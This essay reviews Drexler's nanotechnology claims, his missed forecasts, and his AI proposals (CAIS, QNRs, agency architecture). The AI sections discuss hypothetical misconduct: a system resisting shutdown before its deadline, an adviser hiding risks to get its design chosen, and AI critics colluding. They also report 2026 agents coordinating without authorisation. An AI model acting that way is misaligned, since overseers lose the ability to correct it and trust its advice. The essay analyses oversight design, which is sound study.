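Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic of Drexler's nanotechnology. According to the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*, he first objected that "fat fingers" made the technology impossible, because controlling a reaction would take several manipulators and there is no room for them around a few atoms. He added that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom might not come off them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that a single tool can hold one reactive molecule against a workpiece, and that the structure of the two can guide the reaction.

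In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley changed his argument. He said that if the machines worked like enzymes, they would need water, and chemistry in water could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that his factories would work without water. That answers the objection to the finished factory, but Smalley's point still matters for developing one, because a programme that begins with proteins has to get from machines that work in water to machines that don't. This is one of the steps still missing.

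Another common objection is that heat keeps molecules constantly shaking at room temperature. *Nanosystems* treats this as a question of stiffness. The typical sideways error of a springy arm is σ = √(k_BT/k_s), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and k_s the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a σ of 0.02 nanometres. Drexler's target is a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, and this arm would stray further than that in a given direction less than once in a million tries. That is still too often for a product that takes billions of operations, but doubling the stiffness reduces the rate to a few in a trillion. Thermal motion does not rule the machines out, provided engineers can make parts this stiff.

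The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines* (2004), made more practical objections. He doubted that small, stiff structures would keep their designed surfaces, expected friction to be a serious problem, and asked how anyone would get from existing tools to the first working machine. He thought biology was a better guide, because its machines are soft and use random motion instead of resisting it. These objections do not rule out Drexler's proposal, but if they are correct, it could be a bad way to build things.

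In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the analysis in *Nanosystems*. Drexler quotes its finding that the arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and notes that the committee compared them to early theoretical work on spaceflight. In the synthesis he goes further and writes that the committee endorsed the soundness of the physical principles and called for a research programme. But the committee concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies of such manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best research path was equally unclear. It favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The review is good evidence against the charge of pseudoscience, but much weaker evidence that the systems would perform as Drexler calculated.

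### The forecasts of 1995

He has been less accurate about dates. In 1993, according to a database of predictions kept by Elon University, he told *Wired* that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He said devices would shrink to molecular dimensions, and a million of the day's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could do a few hundred billion calculations a second, several times as many as the fastest supercomputer of 1993, but nowhere near a million times as many.

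In 1995 he and six other Extropians, members of an online movement of technological optimists, predicted when various technologies would arrive. Maxwell Tabarrok graded the answers in *Grading Extropian Predictions*, which he announced in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023). The EA Forum critic who questioned Drexler's record cited these results in the discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, reporting that Drexler had come last. By the critic's account, Drexler had expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system, none of which exists.

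The critic gave no scores, so his comment does not show how far Drexler was behind the others. He may also have misreported the last forecast, which is very strange. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a ship launched on the day of the forecast would have needed about 14% of the speed of light just to arrive by 2026. Bad records are not unusual among futurists, either. The programmer Dan Luu graded several of them in *futurist predictions* and put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% and Michio Kaku's at 3%. The relatively accurate forecasters in his sample knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from past errors.

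One of Drexler's defenders in the discussion pointed out that in *Engines* he had predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, which hardly anyone else expected in 1986. The same defender said Drexler had since almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies would arrive. Cotton-Barratt argued that if everything on the list arrived in the next thirty years, Drexler's timing would have been off by only a factor of two, which would be mostly a success. The critic was confident that no more than one of the items would arrive in that time.

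Giving up dates is a sensible response to having got them wrong, but it only partly answers the objection. The missed dates are weak evidence against Drexler's claims about what is possible, because the dates never came from physics, but they are much better evidence that he underestimated how long and difficult the path would be. In AI Prospects he still judges the order in which technologies will arrive and how quickly armed forces might change, and he ends the synthesis with "It's later than you think." His record is a good reason to doubt these judgements, even where his account of the options is sound.

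## What the newsletter takes from Drexler's two reports on AI

Drexler wrote two long reports on AI at FHI, and AI Prospects draws on both. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how AI could become extremely capable without anyone building an all-purpose agent. The 2021 report proposes a way for machines to record knowledge. The 2019 report was partly a forecast, and there is now enough evidence to test it.

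### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative to the single machine mind with goals of its own that most writers on superintelligence had imagined. He started from what AI developers were already supplying, such as translation, image recognition and search. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. General intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, which includes the service of developing new ones, so no single service has to be able to do everything.

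Drexler also wanted to replace the usual account of runaway progress, in which a program repeatedly rewrites itself and gets better at doing so. He argued that ordinary research could accelerate in the same way, as better tools help build better tools. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the work of AI researchers, including designing networks, preparing data and running tests. One set of systems builds and tests another, which is then used in a fixed form, so no program has to modify itself. In 2017 researchers were already using algorithms to search for better network designs, though people still had to decide where the algorithms should look.

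Drexler used translation as his example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology helps a system translate, but its task ends once it has produced the text, so it needs no broader goals.

### Why a bounded task need not create a drive for power

Bostrom argued that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to survive and acquire resources, since both help it achieve the goal. Drexler accepts this for agents with long-term goals but denies that every intelligent system is such an agent. Bostrom also held that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this includes goals with a deadline.

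Suppose a system's score for a job is the quality of the result at the deadline, minus penalties for computing time and side effects. If it spends an hour copying itself to another server, its score falls, because the copying uses computing time and nothing after the deadline counts. Optimising such a system more strongly should make it use resources more sparingly.

The argument is sound, but how much it protects depends on how good the bounds are. If someone switches a system off an hour before its deadline, it delivers nothing, so it has some reason to prevent the shutdown. If the job lasts ten years, the deadline limits the system very little. Developers also have to train the system to pursue this score and not something that resembled it during training.

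### A lander for the Moon

In his January 2026 synthesis in AI Prospects, Drexler notes that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no one person understood the whole project. He thinks AI systems could work in the same kind of organisation. The details of the following example are invented, but the division of work is his.

Suppose a space agency wants to land half a tonne of instruments near the Moon's south pole within six years. A conversational system asks what the instruments are for and turns the answers into specifications for mass, power and landing accuracy. Several models then propose competing designs, test them in simulation and revise them. Other models look for flaws, and one finds that a promising design would run out of fuel if its engine performed slightly below expectations.

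People choose among the surviving designs with advice from AI, which is dangerous because an adviser could manipulate them. Suppose a design is worth 80 points if the agency builds it, and the adviser's score depends on what gets built. If an honest description has a 50% chance of persuading the agency, the adviser scores 40 points on average. If hiding the risks raises that chance to 90%, the adviser averages 72. Drexler proposes scoring the adviser on how well the design would perform if the agency chose it. Both descriptions then score 80, so the adviser gains nothing by deceiving the agency. Drexler warns that competition could bring the problem back, because the most popular advisers may be the most flattering.

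Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan. One writes the guidance software and another designs the fuel tanks, each with its own budget and limited authority. Separate systems monitor the work and report to people. If a tank fails its pressure test, the planners propose changes and the agency chooses again.

Drexler does not think this would slow the agency much. Missile defence may require machines to act before anyone can think, but strategic choices usually allow more time. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options. Choosing among them keeps people formally in charge, although an agency that always took the first option would give up most of its control in practice.

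The designers and critics might also conspire. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adapts the 2019 report's section on preventing this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Drexler therefore recommends many different systems with opposing roles, restricted communication and no memory of earlier rounds. A single honest critic should be enough to expose a bad plan. He adds that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

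Diversity among the critics can greatly reduce the chance that a flaw goes unreported. If each of ten critics has a 70% chance of failing to report a flaw, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance is still 70%.

### What the newsletter changes

Drexler keeps this arrangement almost intact in the newsletter and calls it "agency architecture", but he changes his argument for why its parts need not have ambitions. In 2019 he relied mainly on the logic of bounded goals, whereas in November 2025 he relied on how AI systems come into existence.

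Every animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so survival shaped all of its abilities. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce errors on tasks, and developers keep the models that people find useful. The model's own survival is not part of the objective. Drexler compares this process to breeding domestic animals and expects it to produce "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role.

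Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from the writing of people who want power and fear death, and may reproduce that behaviour. Some kinds of training and commercial pressure could also give systems lasting goals. He calls these risks contingent because developers can change the conditions that cause them. But a learned habit of self-preservation could do as much harm as an instinct. The breeding analogy is also only mildly comforting, since people have bred dogs to fight. Drexler worries most about systems that are too good at pleasing people, as social media already is.

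The other big change is the role Drexler gives to general models. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he admits that he "had no idea" in 2019 how strong and general language models would become. He now treats generality as a specialty in itself and puts these models at the centre, where they interpret requests, keep track of the context and direct specialists.

His economic case for specialists starts from the computation needed to train a model, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Larger models also need proportionally more text, so the computation grows with the square of model size. The computing budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would therefore be enough to train 10,000 models of 5 billion, which together have a hundred times as many parameters.

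That comparison favors the specialists too much. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. The large model would need 10 trillion tokens, while the small ones would need 1,000 trillion in total. If the small models shared the same text instead, they would use much of their extra capacity to learn the same things. Drexler notes that he counts only computation, and that adapting existing models avoids the need for some other resources.

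He also argues that recursive improvement is already happening. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes how software for calculating gradients spared researchers a laborious task and let many more of them work with neural networks. AI now helps in the same way with coding, data preparation and experiments. *When AI builds itself* partly fits this account, since Anthropic reports delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and working faster as a result. But Anthropic also thinks the trend could lead to a single system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Such a system would not be rewriting itself, but it would still be a concern if it passed its flaws on to its successor.

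### The QNR report

The 2021 report is about how AI systems store knowledge. A language model holds most of its knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can reliably find the weights behind a particular fact, which makes the fact hard to correct or trace to a source. Text is easy to correct and cite, but a model has to work out its meaning again each time it reads it.

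In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), Drexler argues that machines should be "fully literate", able to read and also to write things worth keeping. They would write in quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). The abstract of the full report, *QNRs*, describes the basic change as upgrading "words to embeddings and syntax to graphs". An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network has learned to use to represent a meaning. Similar meanings have vectors close together. The graph shows how the meanings are connected.

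In a QNR of the sentence "The bank cut its rate because inflation fell," the vector for the bank could identify a central bank rather than the side of a river. Another vector could represent a small cut that everyone expected, for which English has no single word. Links between the vectors would show who cut what, and why. Vectors also suit machine learning because training works through small adjustments, which a network can make to a vector but not to a word.

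Vectors can represent a great many distinct meanings. In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), Drexler considers vectors of 4,096 numbers, a typical size. He compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random vectors typically have a similarity within about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, of zero. A similarity of 0.15 is more than nine times that, so it almost never happens by chance. The space can hold more than 10²⁰ vectors without any two being more similar than 0.15.

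A store of QNRs would combine some advantages of text and weights:

| | Text | Model weights | QNR store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a fact | Search for words or related passages | Prompt the model | Search for vectors close to the query |
| Correcting it | Edit the passage | Retrain, perhaps disturbing other knowledge | Replace the entry |
| Tracing its source | Add a citation | No reliable method | Attach a link to the entry |
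| Sharing it | Give it to anyone who knows the language | Copy the model | Give it to any model that can translate the vectors |
| Checking it by eye | Read it | Not practical | Translate it into text first |

Sharing is hard because two models trained separately may use different vectors for the same meaning. Drexler expects small added networks to translate one model's vectors into the other's.

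### Large Knowledge Models

Drexler brought the proposal into the newsletter with a new name and a more political purpose. In *Large Knowledge Models* (2025), he argues that policymakers miss good options because the relevant knowledge is scattered across many fields. AI systems would turn documents into bundles of vectors, compare them with those already in the store, combine what agrees and record the sources. A language model would draw on the bundles as it worked. He expects competing stores, some of them private, which should reduce the risk of one store's mistakes spreading to everyone.

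The graph is less prominent in *LLMs and Beyond* than it was in 2021. Drexler leaves named things and the relations between them largely to ordinary graph databases, whose entries can point to bundles of vectors. This is a sensible change because such databases already exist.

AI systems have moved only part of the way toward this design. Many now look up documents before answering, often using vectors to find them, but they usually retrieve text. Microsoft researchers went further with KBLaM, which takes knowledge out of the weights. It turns a knowledge base into pairs of vectors and feeds them directly into a language model's attention layers, which select the information to use. But KBLaM starts from facts that someone has already organised, and is a long way from a shared literature that machines write and improve. In the January 2026 synthesis, Drexler still described the separation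 of knowledge from model size as something that "emerging advances promise".

A library of QNRs may also be less urgently needed than it seemed. In *QNR Prospects* (2022), Bayesian Investor doubted that simply scaling up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would produce human-level generality at a plausible cost. He expected faster progress partly because of Drexler's ideas about storing knowledge. Progress since then has been very fast, and it required more than scaling but not a library of QNRs.

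Drexler's two proposals also conflict. He argues that dividing work among AI systems makes it easier to supervise, because people can inspect what passes between the systems. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he expects those systems to switch from exchanging text to exchanging vectors. That would be faster and more precise, but the supervisors would need another AI to interpret the messages.

### How the CAIS forecast has held up

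OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the 2019 report, and AI soon developed in a direction Drexler had not expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay on the EA Forum, makes the main criticism, that readers of the report could easily picture developers training a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. Developers instead built foundation models, large general models that they adapt to many tasks. The essay acknowledges that Drexler may not have intended that picture and that the core of CAIS may still hold.

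Drexler conceded much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report, he writes that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services". He had also argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because one model can do many things. He still thought general agents unnecessary, but now considered their development likely. In his defence, he argued that developers adapt general models to particular jobs, so the services remain even though they share a common source.

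The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued for more unified systems before most of this happened. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), he gave the example of a chief executive, a job for which an AI can't be trained through millions of attempts because each decision may take years to show its effects. An AI that did the job well would probably have learned general skills elsewhere and applied them to it. Language models have largely confirmed the point about general skills. But one system need not also hold all the authority, and Drexler's agency architecture would still divide it.

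A related objection concerns motives. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a LessWrong post, links success at long tasks with goal-directed behaviour, because a system that keeps finding ways around unexpected obstacles is behaving as if it wants something. One participant replied that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting it. This is true, but another pointed out that the question was whether a system could do such work without wanting anything at all. Drexler's best answer is to keep each system's job short and leave persistence to the organisation. This works only if the people who deploy AI accept the extra structure, and someone who wants money may prefer an agent that keeps earning it.

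By January 2026 Drexler thought events had proved him right. In the synthesis he claims that compound systems, made of several models and other programs, have become dominant. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also favour specialisation, and question whether even humans are truly general. But they argue for what developers should do, so their paper is weak evidence about what developers are doing.

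The claim about compound systems is true but easier to satisfy than the original forecast. One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It certainly has many parts. Yet a general model interprets the request, makes the plan and decides which tools to use. Biomni supports Drexler's later view of general models as coordinators much better than it supports the picture of 2019. (For the wider industry trend he relies partly on an AI-written summary that he did not check, and he tells readers not to cite its details as facts.)

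The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. As Drexler anticipated, developers often run teams of agents in which one assigns work and others write code, search or check results. But many of these agents are the same general model with different instructions, so they may share blind spots. Developers also give general models long, loosely specified jobs, and the models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a job may still end on a fixed date, but the model chooses many of the steps that Drexler would divide among separate systems.

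In 2026 some AI agents communicated and coordinated in ways that nobody had authorised, which counts against part of Drexler's argument about collusion. He was confident that developers would naturally avoid the conditions that make collusion easy, because it was practical to do so. But running many copies of one capable model is cheap and convenient, and keeping them apart takes deliberate effort. The events do not refute his argument as a whole, since he had listed similarity and free communication among those conditions.
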